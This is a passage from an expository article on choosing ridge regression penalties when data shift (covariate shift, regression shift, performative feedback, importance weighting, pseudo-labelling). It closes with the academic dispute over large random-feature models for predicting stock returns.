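With two regressors per observation and an SNR of 10, the signal must lie in directions with at least 1.8 times the average variance. At an SNR of 0.1, those directions must have at least 81 times the average variance, or 11 times with an unlimited number of regressors per observation. For weak signals, covariate shift of this kind will rarely justify a negative penalty.

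In a simulation with 1.5 regressors per observation and an SNR of 50, Patil and colleagues split the signal equally between the new data's strongest direction (variance 3) and weakest direction (variance 1/3). The ratio of 1.67 exceeds the threshold of 1.54, so the best penalty is negative. But by their risk formula it is only about −0.004, and it lowers the excess error by less than 0.1% compared with no penalty. Using 0.03, the best penalty for the training distribution, would give an error about 2% above the minimum.

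### When the relation itself changes

Regression shift can matter much more. Consider one regressor with variance one and a coefficient β = 1 in the training data, which OLS estimates with a variance of 0.25. The coefficient in the new data is β₀. Multiplying the OLS estimate by c gives an excess error of

(β₀ − cβ)² + 0.25c²,

which is smallest at

c = ββ₀/(β² + 0.25).

The denominator is the average squared length of the old estimate, as in every earlier shrinkage formula. The numerator now contains the product of the old and new coefficients, because the old data help only to the extent that the two agree. In terms of the ridge penalty λ, c is 1/(1 + λ).

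| New coefficient β₀ | Best factor | Best λ | Error at best factor | Error at c = 0.8 | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.375 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 4 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

If the effect halves, the best factor halves too, and an analyst who keeps the old factor of 0.8 does no better than the zero predictor. That break-even point does not depend on the noise. For a factor c that was best before the change, the excess error on the new data is

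β₀² − cβ(2β₀ − β),

and the zero predictor's is β₀². With a positive β, the fitted regression therefore beats zero only if β₀ is more than half of β. More data or less noise would bring c closer to one, but would not move this threshold.

With several uncorrelated regressors and one common factor, the product ββ₀ becomes Σβⱼβ₀ⱼ. The best factor is then the old one multiplied by

k = Σβⱼβ₀ⱼ/‖β‖²,

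which is the share of the old effects that survives. If half of the squared length belongs to coefficients that fall to zero and the rest stay the same, k is 0.5. Entirely new effects, on regressors that had none before, do not change k, since the old data contain nothing about them. And if the changes average zero and have nothing to do with the old coefficients, k is one on average. The forecasts then get worse but need no additional shrinkage. Forecasters should therefore shrink more when they expect effects to fade, as many expect of patterns in stock returns, but not merely because they expect effects to change.

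The adjustment can change the best penalty substantially. With an SNR of 0.1 and 50 uncorrelated regressors for 100 observations, the best penalty was 5 and the best factor one-sixth. If k is 0.5, the factor falls to one-twelfth and the best penalty rises to 11. For the best penalty to be negative, the effects would have to grow by a factor of more than 1 + γ/SNR, or 6 in this case. In the one-coefficient example, where the signal is much stronger, growth of more than 25% is enough.

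### The general condition

Patil and colleagues extend this to correlated regressors whose distribution stays the same. Their formula for the excess error adds two terms to the usual bias and variance. One is a constant, the cost of the change in the coefficients, which no penalty affects. The other is

2 Σ wⱼsⱼβⱼ(β₀ⱼ − βⱼ),

where wⱼ = μ/(sⱼ + μ) is the fraction of the coefficient that shrinkage removes in direction j. When an effect has weakened without changing sign, β₀ⱼ − βⱼ has the opposite sign to βⱼ. The term is then negative, and more shrinkage reduces the error. When an effect has grown, the term is positive and shrinkage does additional harm.

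With fewer regressors than observations and almost no noise, the best penalty is negative if

Σ (1 − wⱼ)²βⱼ(β₀ⱼ − βⱼ) > 0

for every μ from zero upward. Without a shift a negative penalty is never best in this setting. If the regressors are uncorrelated with equal variances, the condition is simply k > 1. Patil and colleagues also give a version that allows for more noise, which raises the bar as in the one-coefficient example. With more regressors than observations, the best penalty is negative if k-type growth of this sort comes on top of the in-distribution condition for a negative penalty.

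Their simulation for this case has one regressor for every two observations, an SNR of 50, and coefficients that double in the new data. The best penalty is negative. By their risk formula, it is about −0.03 and reduces the excess error only from 0.84 for OLS to 0.79. Doubling the OLS coefficients would reduce the excess error to about 0.04.

Negative ridge does so badly because it mostly enlarges the coefficients in low-variance directions, which contribute little to the signal. Half of the squared coefficients lie in a direction with variance 3 and half in a direction with variance 1/3, so nine-tenths of the signal's variance comes from the first. A penalty of −0.03 raises the coefficient there by less than 3%. Doubling it would take a penalty far beyond the stable limit, which is set by the lowest-variance directions. If a forecaster has reason to think all the effects have grown, a common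 multiplier such as Freeman's is a much better tool.

### More data can make the forecasts worse

A fitted regression normally improves with more training data, but under regression shift, whether it does depends on how the analyst tunes it. In the one-coefficient formula, β₀² − cβ(2β₀ − β), more data raise c toward one. This lowers the error if β₀ is more than half of β. The error rises if β₀ is less than half of β, because the analyst learns an outdated relation more precisely and shrinks it less. With β = 1 and β₀ = 0.25, the error rises from 0.46 at c = 0.8 to 0.56 with unlimited data, whereas ignoring the regressor would give an error of 0.06.

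*Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) finds both patterns in high-dimensional ridge regression under regression shift, which it calls concept shift. If the shift is strong enough, ridge fails to generalise even with infinite data. If the regressors have unequal variances, the error can change direction as the sample grows. For example, ridge learns the high-variance directions first, so if the effects in those directions are stable and those in the other directions have reversed, the error can first fall and then rise. The paper's formulas also matched the errors of a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that had to infer the regression from examples in its input.

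Patil and colleagues prove that, with the best penalty for the new distribution, ridge's error on the new data never increases as the number of observations per regressor grows. This holds under any covariate or regression shift, because a suitable penalty can always remove the misleading effect of the additional data. But the best penalty depends on the unknown new coefficients, and they give no way to find it from data.

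### Excluding digits from the test data

Patil and colleagues also tested a shift on real images by adapting Kobak and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. They again used 64 training images at a time, but with 1,000 random features instead of 2,000. The 10,000 test images came from the same collection as the training images, but Patil and colleagues removed the images of some digits. They then looked for the penalty with the lowest average error over 100 training samples. The last column gives the average value of the remaining digits, assuming all ten are equally common.

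| Digits removed from the test data | Best λ | Average remaining digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 4.56 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 | 4.75 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 | 5.14 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 | 5.83 |

The last entry, 1.44, is positive and not a misprint, although the original table's caption describes a penalty that becomes steadily more negative. The paper's appendix states that the best penalty becomes positive again when the digit 1 is also removed, and suggests that this removal weakens the alignment between the signal and the features.

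The experiment shows that a change in the test data can move the best penalty a long way, and not always in the same direction. It is harder to tell which kind of shift is responsible, because removing images by digit selects on the outcome, which changes both the distribution of the features and their relation to the outcome. It also changes the average outcome, while the model's intercept was fitted to all ten digits and does not adjust. The average changes most in the final step (last column), where the pattern breaks. This may be part of the explanation, though the paper does not test it.

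As the theorem predicts, the error with the best penalty for each test set fell steadily as the training sample grew from 25 to 200 images. The error was higher for test sets that lacked more digits.

### Forecasts that change the data

Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. A bank's credit score leads applicants to change whatever the score rewards, and a published forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. *Performative learning* studies this feedback. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2026; first circulated in 2025) examines how the best ridge penalty depends on this feedback.

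In their model the analyst fits a regression, deploys it, collects new data that have reacted to it, and fits again. With one regressor of variance one, a deployed coefficient b changes the true coefficient in the next round from β to β + δb, where δ is the strength of the feedback. If each sample is large enough to remove all noise, the next ridge estimate is

(β + δb)/(1 + λ).

After a few rounds the estimate settles at β/(1 + λ − δ). With δ = 0.2 and no penalty, the coefficient ends up 25% too large, because each model strengthens the relation in the data used to fit the next one. A penalty of λ = δ cancels the feedback exactly. If the feedback weakens the relation instead, δ is negative and so is the best penalty. This reason for a penalty remains even with unlimited data, as does the need for extra shrinkage when effects fade.

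Feedback strength usually differs between regressors, so a single penalty cannot cancel all the feedback. Cyffers and colleagues show that, for weak feedback and uncorrelated regressors with variance one, the best penalty is roughly the average feedback strength. The remaining excess error is roughly ‖β‖² times the variance of the strengths. If half the regressors have a strength of 0 and half 0.4, the best penalty is about 0.2 and the remaining excess error is about 4% of the signal's variance.

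These errors are relative to the original relation, before any model influenced it. Cyffers and colleagues chose this standard partly because a model can otherwise score well by making people more predictable.

### Feedback with noisy estimates

When regressors outnumber observations, reinforcing feedback still raises the best penalty if there is little noise, but lowers it if there is a lot. When regressors far outnumber observations, the effect reverses at the point where the signal has about twice the variance of the noise.

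A version with one noisy coefficient shows why. Let c be the best shrinkage factor without feedback. For weak feedback, the best factor becomes approximately

c + δc²(2 − 3c).

Reinforcing feedback exaggerates the relation, which calls for more shrinkage, but it also makes the relation easier to detect in the noise, which calls for less. These effects cancel at c = 2/3, where the squared coefficient is twice the variance of its estimate. With δ = 0.2, a shrinkage factor of 0.8 falls to about 0.75, while a factor of 0.5 rises to about 0.525. An analyst who expects reinforcing feedback should therefore shrink slightly less when signals are weak.

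Reinforcing feedback also lowers the smallest achievable error in the noisy setting. In the one-coefficient example with an estimation variance of 0.25, this error falls from 0.20 to about 0.15, because the feedback amplifies the signal but not the noise. This benefit depends on testing the model against the original relation. Cyffers and colleagues find that reinforcing feedback raises the smallest achievable error if the test data have also reacted to the model.

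They tested the theory on house prices, with 8 regressors, and on law students' grades, with 22. No available data set records real feedback of this kind, so they altered the outcomes in real data in each round according to their model. With 4,000 observations per round, the best penalty and the error both rose as the feedback strengthened, as the theory for large samples predicts. With only 100 observations per round in the law-school data, both fell as the feedback strengthened, as in the theory for noisy estimates.

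Another experiment used a neural network to make credit decisions, and rejected applicants could copy some features from other people. A penalty on the squared weights prevented much of the loss in accuracy, and the best penalty was larger when the feedback was stronger.

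## 2000 to 2026: choosing a penalty for data that have changed

Cross-validation on the training data estimates the error for new data from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, it can select the wrong penalty, except in special cases such as covariate shift with an isotropic signal. Validating on outcomes from the new distribution would solve the problem, but forecasters usually don't have those outcomes yet. A hospital that adopts another hospital's model knows its own patients' ages and test results long before it knows their outcomes. Several methods therefore try to choose a penalty from the new regressors alone.

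### Weighting the old observations

Under covariate shift, every training observation is still a valid example of how the outcome depends on the regressors. Some kinds of observation are just too common in the training data and others too rare. *Importance weighting* corrects this by giving an observation with regressors x the weight

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the training data.

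Averaging any quantity over the training distribution with these weights gives its average over the new distribution, because the training density cancels.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) used such weights to fit models. In large samples, the density ratio is the best weight if the model is wrong. For example, the best straight line through a curve depends on where the new data lie. If the model is right, the same coefficients hold everywhere and equal weights are best. In samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between equal weights and the density ratio.

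Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the weights to the validation errors instead. In the leave-one-out version, the estimated error is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ)²,

where ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction for observation i from a fit to the others. By the argument above, each term averages to the error on new data of a fit to n − 1 observations. This holds for any model and any measure of error, provided that the analyst knows the density ratio and it is finite.

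### When a few weights dominate

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Suppose a hospital has 100 training patients, of whom 95 live in the city and 5 in the country, and the new patients will be half urban and half rural. A rural patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and an urban patient gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Suppose also that two penalties have these expected squared errors:

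| Penalty | Urban | Rural | Training mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Heavy | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

Ordinary cross-validation favours the heavy penalty, which is the wrong choice for the new patients. If the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 per patient, ordinary cross-validation chooses the heavy penalty in about 95% of samples. Weighted cross-validation estimates the difference correctly on average, at 0.10 in favour of the light penalty. But five patients have half of the total weight, so the standard error is 0.11, and the method still chooses the wrong penalty about one time in five.

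A common measure of this loss is the effective number of observations, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 19 here instead of 100. With only one rural patient, it would be 4. If rural patients made up 1% of the training population, more than a third of samples of this size would contain none, and no weighting could correct for their absence.

The problem gets much worse with many regressors. If 50 independent, normally distributed regressors each shift their mean by 0.3 standard deviations, the average squared weight is e^(50 × 0.09), or about 90. About 9,000 weighted observations then give only as much precision as 100 unweighted ones. If the variance of a normal regressor at least doubles, the variance of the weights is infinite. These figures apply only if the analyst knows the density ratio, which is hard to estimate in many dimensions.

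One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between zero and one. Taking square roots in the hospital example increases the effective number of observations from 19 to 72, but reduces rural patients' share of the weight from 50% to 19%. Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation by using it to choose this power rather than a ridge penalty. They fitted a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and new inputs centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average error on the new data was 0.356 when the power was chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when it was chosen by weighted cross-validation. The best power in hindsight gave 0.069.

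Weighting helps most when the model is badly wrong, as the straight line was in that test. The gains were much smaller on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, where the task was to tell two intended movements apart. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three sets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and tied on the other 11.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average over several powers instead of choosing one. They fit a weighted regression for each power, from zero (OLS) to one (full weighting), and combine the fits in proportions estimated from the data. If the linear model is wrong, the result is as good in large samples as the best possible average of these fits. If the model is right, an added penalty makes the average consist almost entirely of the OLS fit. In their simulations, averaging often beat rules that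 select one power. The theory assumes a fixed number of regressors, smaller than the number of observations, so it does not cover the regressions where ridge helps most.

### Labelling the new data with a model

Weighting the fit may be unnecessary if the model is flexible enough to include the truth. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory for *kernel ridge regression*, which applies the ridge penalty to a large, possibly infinite, set of functions of the regressors, so it can fit curves. If the truth is among the curves it can fit and the density ratio is bounded, the error of unweighted ridge falls at the best possible rate with a suitable penalty. If the truth is not among those curves, unweighted ridge can converge to the wrong curve even with unlimited data, and weighting is necessary.

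In the first case, the analyst only has to find a suitable penalty. *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wang, 2023) illustrates the problem with 250 noisy observations of a curve. Five-sixths of these observations lie in the left half of the range, while five-sixths of the new data lie in the right half.

| Penalty | Excess error, training distribution | Excess error, new distribution |
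|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.0032 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| 0.0128 | 0.046 | 0.100 |

The middle penalty suits the left half but flattens the curve too much on the right, where data are sparse. Wang's method, *pseudo-labelling*, chooses a penalty without any new outcomes:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a candidate model for each penalty on a list.
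3. On the other half, fit a single model with a very light penalty, of order 1/n.
4. Use that model to predict an outcome, or pseudo-label, for each new observation, and select the candidate whose predictions are closest to the pseudo-labels on average.

It seems odd to judge good models by their distance from a poor one. The reason it works is visible in the squared distance at one new point. Let f be the true value there, f̂ a candidate's prediction and f̃ the pseudo-label. Then

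(f̂ − f̃)² = (f̂ − f)² − 2(f̂ − f)(f̃ − f) + (f̃ − f)².

The first term on the right is the error the analyst wants to know. The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice. Because the two halves of the data are independent, the middle term averages to zero if the pseudo-labels are right on average. Noise in the pseudo-labels therefore does limited harm, but their bias does not average out. A heavily penalised labelling model would pull the pseudo-labels toward zero and favour candidates with too much shrinkage.

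In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes and counts, and tested this point in a simulation with 16,000 observations. The final excess error was 0.011 with a labelling penalty of 0.00001 and 0.114 with a penalty of 0.001.

### How good the chosen penalty is

Wang proves that pseudo-labelling does as well, up to logarithmic factors, as ridge regression trained on a smaller number of labelled observations from the new distribution. For a linear model, that number depends on how much the variance has grown in the direction where it grew most. If it has grown 19-fold, as in the earlier example where strong and weak directions swap, n training observations are roughly as useful as n/19 labelled observations from the new distribution when n is large. Importance weights would have infinite variance under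 the same shift.

The bound on the excess error for p regressors is of order p divided by this reduced sample size, so it is weak when p is close to n. Weak signals are also a problem because they leave the pseudo-labels mostly noise. Suppose an analyst splits 200 observations of 50 uncorrelated regressors into two halves, uses OLS for the labels, and has an SNR of 0.1. The best common factor for the candidates is one-sixth. Even with unlimited new observations of the regressors and no shift, the factor that pseudo-labelling selects has a standard deviation of about 0.14 and is zero in about one sample in nine.

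These mistakes do fairly little harm, as with generalised cross-validation. With σ² = 1, a factor of 0.31 raises the excess error only from 0.083 to 0.096. Splitting the data raises it by about as much as a typical mistake, since a well-tuned fit to all 200 observations would have an excess error of 0.071. An analyst can refit the model on all the data after choosing the penalty, but the guarantee does not cover this step.

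Both papers tested the method on larger samples with stronger signals. Wang increased the training sample from 2,000 to 32,000 observations and made the shift more severe. The fitted error fell by a factor of about 5.1 with pseudo-labelling and 3.8 with ordinary validation. Choosing the penalty with the true values at the new points gave a factor of 4.8, which was not significantly different from the pseudo-labelling result. In Weill and Wang's hardest simulation, also with 32,000 observations, the excess error was 0.043 with pseudo-labels, 0.136 with ordinary validation, and 0.027 with the true probabilities.

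They also used measurements of 900 raisins to predict which of two varieties each belonged to. To create a covariate shift, they selected the training and test raisins partly by one of the measurements. The best penalty for the test raisins was about 100 times larger than the best for the training raisins, whereas in Wang's example it was smaller. The table shows the average error over 100 random splits, measured by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily.

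| Choice of penalty | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 0.502 |
| Weighted cross-validation, two ways of estimating the weights | 0.478 and 0.469 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.428 |
| Validation with the new outcomes | 0.373 |

Pseudo-labelling closed a little over half of the gap between ordinary validation and validation with the new outcomes, and the better weighted method closed about a quarter. These results come from a single data set with only seven regressors, and its artificial shift satisfies the assumptions of both approaches.

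### One fit or several

Training data often come from several sources, such as hospitals with different kinds of patients. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) ask in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* whether to fit one ridge regression to all the data or to fit each source separately and average the predictions. In their model, the sources have the same coefficients but different average values of the regressors.

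If the signal is isotropic, a single well-tuned ridge fit always predicts at least as well as the average of well-tuned separate fits. The earlier formulas for ridge errors give an idea of the difference. Take two equally large sources with uncorrelated regressors, as many regressors as observations in total, an SNR of 1 and σ² = 1:

| Method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| One fit, no penalty | unbounded |
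| Average of two fits, no penalty | 0.875 |
| Average of two fits, best penalties | 0.695 |
| One fit, best penalty | 0.618 |
| Zero predictor | 1 |

Fitting each source separately gives a lower error than combining them only when there is no penalty and the combined data have as many observations as regressors, so that the model can just fit them exactly. Each source alone then has twice as many regressors as observations, which keeps its fit stable. With tuned penalties, the two methods have errors of 0.094 and 0.092 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, so the choice between them hardly matters.

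For fixed coefficients there is no simple ranking, because the best way to average the fits depends on how the coefficients align with the differences between sources. Pooling is also no longer justified if the coefficients differ between sources.

### Tuning without any new data

Some users must choose their settings before they have any new data, even the regressors. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how well this works for 12 methods that produce prediction intervals. They used seven engineering data sets, including ones on concrete strength and power-plant output, and tuned everything on the old data. They then tested each method on a random sample, a mild shift that still overlapped the training data, and a hard shift. The hard shifts included concrete older than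 any in the training data and an air-quality sensor that stayed in use from autumn into winter.

Improvements found in validation on the old data carried over to the random samples and the mild shifts, but for the hard shifts their rank correlation with actual improvement was only 0.04. Intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 40% to 75% on average, depending on the method. A twelfth method, which uses importance weights, gave no finite interval for 85% of the hard-shift points. This happened just as often with exact weights, so the cause was a shortage of relevant old observations rather than error in estimating the weights. The benchmark did not include ridge regression, but the same shortage would limit any choice of ridge penalty.

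### When the coefficients have changed

New regressors contain no information about a regression shift. Suppose every effect has vanished since the training period, while the regressors vary as before. The importance weights then all equal one, and the pseudo-labels still follow the old relation, so both methods select the old penalty. Weill and Wang explicitly exclude this case from their guarantee. A forecaster needs recent outcomes or an assumption about how effects change to handle this case.

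Suppose all effects halve every ten years, and a forecaster fits 50 uncorrelated regressors to the last 20 years of monthly data. The coefficients then reflect the average strength of the effects over those years, which is 2.16 times their present strength. The share of the estimated effects that survives, k, is 0.46. If λ is the best penalty without decay, the best penalty with decay is

(1 + λ)/k − 1.

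With a present SNR of 0.05 and σ² = 1, the penalty should rise from 0.9 to 3.1:

| Forecast | Common factor | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned as if nothing had changed | 0.53 | 0.059 |
| Adjusted for decay | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0.050 |

Ignoring the decay makes the forecast worse than predicting zero. If the forecaster adjusts for this decay but the effects have not faded at all, the forecast still keeps 71% of the possible gain over predicting zero.

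Ordinary cross-validation would choose a factor near 0.53, because randomly chosen folds cover the same years as the data used for fitting. *Time-ordered validation* avoids this by testing on later data. For each month in the validation period, the forecaster fits the model with each candidate penalty to the preceding 20 years and predicts that month's outcome. The forecaster then compares the penalties by their average squared error across all the months. If real forecasts look a year ahead, the test month should also come a year after the end of the fitting data. The errors then include the decay that usually occurs between fitting and forecasting, so the forecaster doesn't have to specify its rate. In this example, the method would still shrink somewhat too little, because the signal was stronger in earlier years.

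The forecaster can also estimate the factor directly, as the slope from regressing recent outcomes on the old model's predictions. Copas studied this slope, and it is only one number to estimate. But with a signal this weak, the forecaster would need about 150 months of recent outcomes before the slope was two standard errors from zero. By then the effects would have more than halved again. Time-ordered validation can use more years of forecasts, but it assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, and it gives no warning of a break unlike any in the validation period.

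## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over predicting stock returns

In stock market data, the signal is weak, there are few observations for each possible regressor, and the relations between regressors and returns drift. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that forecasters should nevertheless use as many regressors as they can compute, far more than they have observations. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2024. Lee (2025), in *AQR's hard to believe study spurs clash*, reported that at least six papers had challenged it by August 2025. Much of the dispute is about what shrinkage does in such a large model and whether the model learns anything from the data.

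### Fifteen predictors and 12,000 features

Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return of the US stock market, above the risk-free interest rate, from 1926 to 2020. They start with 15 predictors, namely last month's market return and 14 standard variables such as inflation, the Treasury bill rate and the ratio of dividends to prices. Nobody knows how these variables combine to affect returns, so the analyst turns them into *random Fourier features*. Each feature is a random weighted sum of the predictors, passed through a wave:

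sin(2ω·x) or cos(2ω·x),

where x contains the 15 predictors and ω contains 15 random normal weights. Every new draw of ω gives another pair of features. A linear regression on enough of these waves can approximate almost any smooth function of the predictors.

Each month they fit a ridge regression to the previous 12 months, forecast the next return and take a position in the market proportional to the forecast. They try models with up to 12,000 features, and penalties from 0.001 to 1,000. The largest model has 1,000 times as many features as observations, and with the smallest penalty it fits all 12 returns almost exactly.

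They judge the strategy mainly by its *Sharpe ratio*, its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. The improvement over holding the market reaches about 0.47 a year, with a t-statistic near 3. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 for the largest models. The strategy rarely bet against the market, and it cut its position before 14 of 15 recessions. Yet most models forecast worse than the zero predictor, with an out-of-sample R² well below zero.

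### Why a bad forecast can make money

A strategy's Sharpe ratio does not depend on the scale of its positions. Suppose a signal explains 1% of the variance of returns, and a forecaster gets its direction right but its size ten times too large. The out-of-sample R² is −80%. The positions are also ten times too large, but this multiplies both the average return and the standard deviation of returns by ten, so the Sharpe ratio does not change. Shrinking every forecast by a common factor, as James and Stein did, therefore cannot improve the Sharpe ratio. Ridge regression can improve it because it changes the relative weights of the principal directions.

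Kelly and colleagues prove that, once features outnumber observations, adding more features is expected to raise both R² and the Sharpe ratio. Each new feature brings the model closer to the true relation, which raises the expected return. The forecasts also vary less, for the same reason that error falls again in double descent. An explicit penalty lowers the expected return but usually lowers the volatility by more, especially when there is about one feature per observation.

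The theorem assumes that the true relationship stays fixed as the model grows. In the lecture slides *Virtue of Complexity*, 양 (2025) points out that the Sharpe ratio tends to fall if the model already contains every relevant regressor and the true relationship becomes more complex.

The theory also assumes that every feature has the same expected strength, so the best penalty for squared error is again γ/SNR. With 1,000 features per observation and an SNR of 0.05, the best penalty is 20,000, which is 20 times the largest in the study. If the features are uncorrelated, even half the best penalty does no better than predicting zero, so every penalty in the study would be too small. This is consistent with the negative R², as is Shen and Xiu's theorem on unpenalised fits to weak signals.

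### A weighted average of twelve returns

Stefan Nagel, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that anyone could learn about slow-moving predictors from a single year. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, starts by rewriting the forecast. When features outnumber observations and there is no penalty, the forecast for a month with features x₀ is

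x₀ᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₁₂y₁₂,

a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window. The weights depend on how closely this month's features resemble those of each earlier month. They do not depend on the returns. That is true of OLS as well, so it is no objection by itself. The question is whether 12 months contain enough different conditions for the comparison to be informative.

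With thousands of Fourier features, the similarity of two months approaches exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their 15 original predictors. Most of these predictors move slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar. Suppose that d² grows by v for every month between two observations. The similarity of months k apart is then ρᵏ, with ρ = e^(−2v), and the whole formula reduces to

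forecast = ρ × last month's return.

ρ is 0.61 when v is 0.25, and it falls to 0.37 if the predictors become more volatile and v rises to 0.5. The forecast therefore follows the latest return, which makes it a *momentum* rule, and it shrinks toward zero when the predictors are volatile. Real distances are less regular, and Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features in each window, which spreads some weight over older months. In the data, the latest return still gets the largest average weight.

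In this model, the amount of shrinkage depends on how far the predictors have moved, whereas it normally depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how strong the signal is.

Nagel then built a rule that uses no regression. It multiplies the last 12 returns by weights of 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides their sum by the average variance of the predictors over the window. The table compares the *information ratios* of this rule and the 12,000-feature strategy, with t-statistics in brackets. An information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio but excludes the return that comes from exposure to the market.

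| Data | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.255 (2.4) | 0.388 (3.7) |
| Artificial returns with reversals | −0.193 (−1.8) | −0.432 (−4.1) |
| Predictors with scrambled signs | 0.228 (2.2) | 0.388 (3.7) |

On the actual data, the simple rule accounts for about two-thirds of the large model's abnormal return. The remainder has an information ratio of 0.100 and a t-statistic of 0.9, so it may be zero. The simple rule also cuts its position before recessions, because the predictors tend to become more volatile then. Almost all the abnormal gains of both strategies came before the 1980s.

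### Reversed returns and scrambled predictors

The second row of the table comes from a test of whether the model's forecasts adapt when momentum stops working. Nagel added a random series to the market returns, built so that high values tend to be followed by low ones over the next two months. The large model kept producing momentum forecasts, and trading on them lost money.

This test is hard to pass because the added series reverses only weakly. Its correlations with its own values one and two months earlier are about −0.15 and −0.19, and a correlation estimated from 12 observations has a standard error of about 0.3, so no method could reliably detect the reversal from a year of data. The result supports Nagel's argument about short windows, but it is weak evidence against large models trained on more data.

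For the third row, Nagel kept the returns but changed the predictors, randomizing the sign of each month's shock to each predictor while keeping its size. This preserves the predictors' persistence and the timing of their volatility. Although it destroys any linear relation to returns and simple interactions between predictors, the information ratio hardly fell.

Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test using artificial predictors with realistic persistence, but in theirs the strategy stopped working. The shocks in their test had constant volatility, so the model could no longer vary its positions with volatility, as Nagel points out. Together, the tests suggest that the strategy's success depended on when the predictors were volatile and hardly at all on whether they rose or fell. A nonlinear model could in principle learn to use such volatility, but 12 returns are very little data to learn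 from.

The market strategy does better with 12 months of data than with longer windows. A method that learns from data should normally improve with more of it, so this also suggests that the strategy is not learning, although rapid drift in the true relation could also explain the advantage of short windows. Nagel finds the same momentum behaviour with windows of 60 and 120 months.

Nagel does not reject large models in general. In related work that chooses among thousands of individual stocks, training on 360 months of data gave a much higher Sharpe ratio than training on 12, which Nagel reads as a sign of real learning. Even under the theory of Kelly and colleagues, very short samples should yield little. Nagel reads their calibration as giving a strategy with ten features per observation a Sharpe ratio of 0.05, about one-seventh of what someone who knew the true relation could achieve.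 If that figure is monthly, it is about 0.17 a year. The 12,000-feature model has 1,000 features per observation, rather than ten.

### Four other objections

Jonathan Berk, a Stanford economist, objected in 2023 that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws of the random features, so no investor could have earned them. The objection matters less for the largest models, whose forecasts barely change from one draw to the next.

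In 2025, Daniel Buncic of Stockholm Business School changed two details of the design. He averaged the forecasts over the draws before measuring performance, which removed the advantage of larger models. He also added an intercept, after which performance fell as the number of features rose. The intercept matters because it makes ridge shrink forecasts toward the average return in the training window instead of toward zero. That average is a better target for a market that has usually risen.

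Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) showed that measurement error in the predictors can make the Sharpe ratio fall as complexity increases. Fallahgoul (2025) derived limits on how much any method can learn from a sample of a given size, and concluded that 12 months are too few to learn a complex relation. Fallahgoul also objected that rescaling the features within each window breaks a condition that the theoretical link between Fourier features and similarity requires. Nagel has no proof for the rescaled features either, but forecasts from an adjusted similarity formula had a correlation of 0.93 with the model's own.

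### Kelly and Malamud's answer

*Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly and Malamud, 2025) argues that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. It distinguishes nominal complexity, the number of features, from effective complexity, which also depends on shrinkage. It also stresses that very large models regularise themselves and that a small sample limits what any model can learn.

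Slides by 양 summarize the replies. Kelly and Malamud say they left out the intercept on purpose, to stop the model from simply picking up momentum, and that models with an intercept are highly correlated with momentum strategies. Their reply on averaging is that the average of many small random models is itself a large model. They add that the simple models with high Sharpe ratios have much lower information ratios. They treat the result on noisy predictors as a special case of their own theory, and note that enough added noise will ruin any model.

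They respond to Nagel by citing their own test with artificial predictors, and argue that a model cannot be expected to find a pattern if someone alters the returns but not the predictors. They describe the simple momentum rule as a *distillation*, a compact copy of what the complex model does.

The reply on averaging is sound, because 1,000 regressions on different random features use thousands of features between them. The distillation argument is also partly convincing, because a simple rule could imitate a model that had learned a real pattern. That makes the test with scrambled signs more important than the comparison with the momentum rule. The reply on the intercept is less convincing because, if the aim was to keep momentum out, Nagel's weights suggest that the attempt failed.

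### How much is there to predict?

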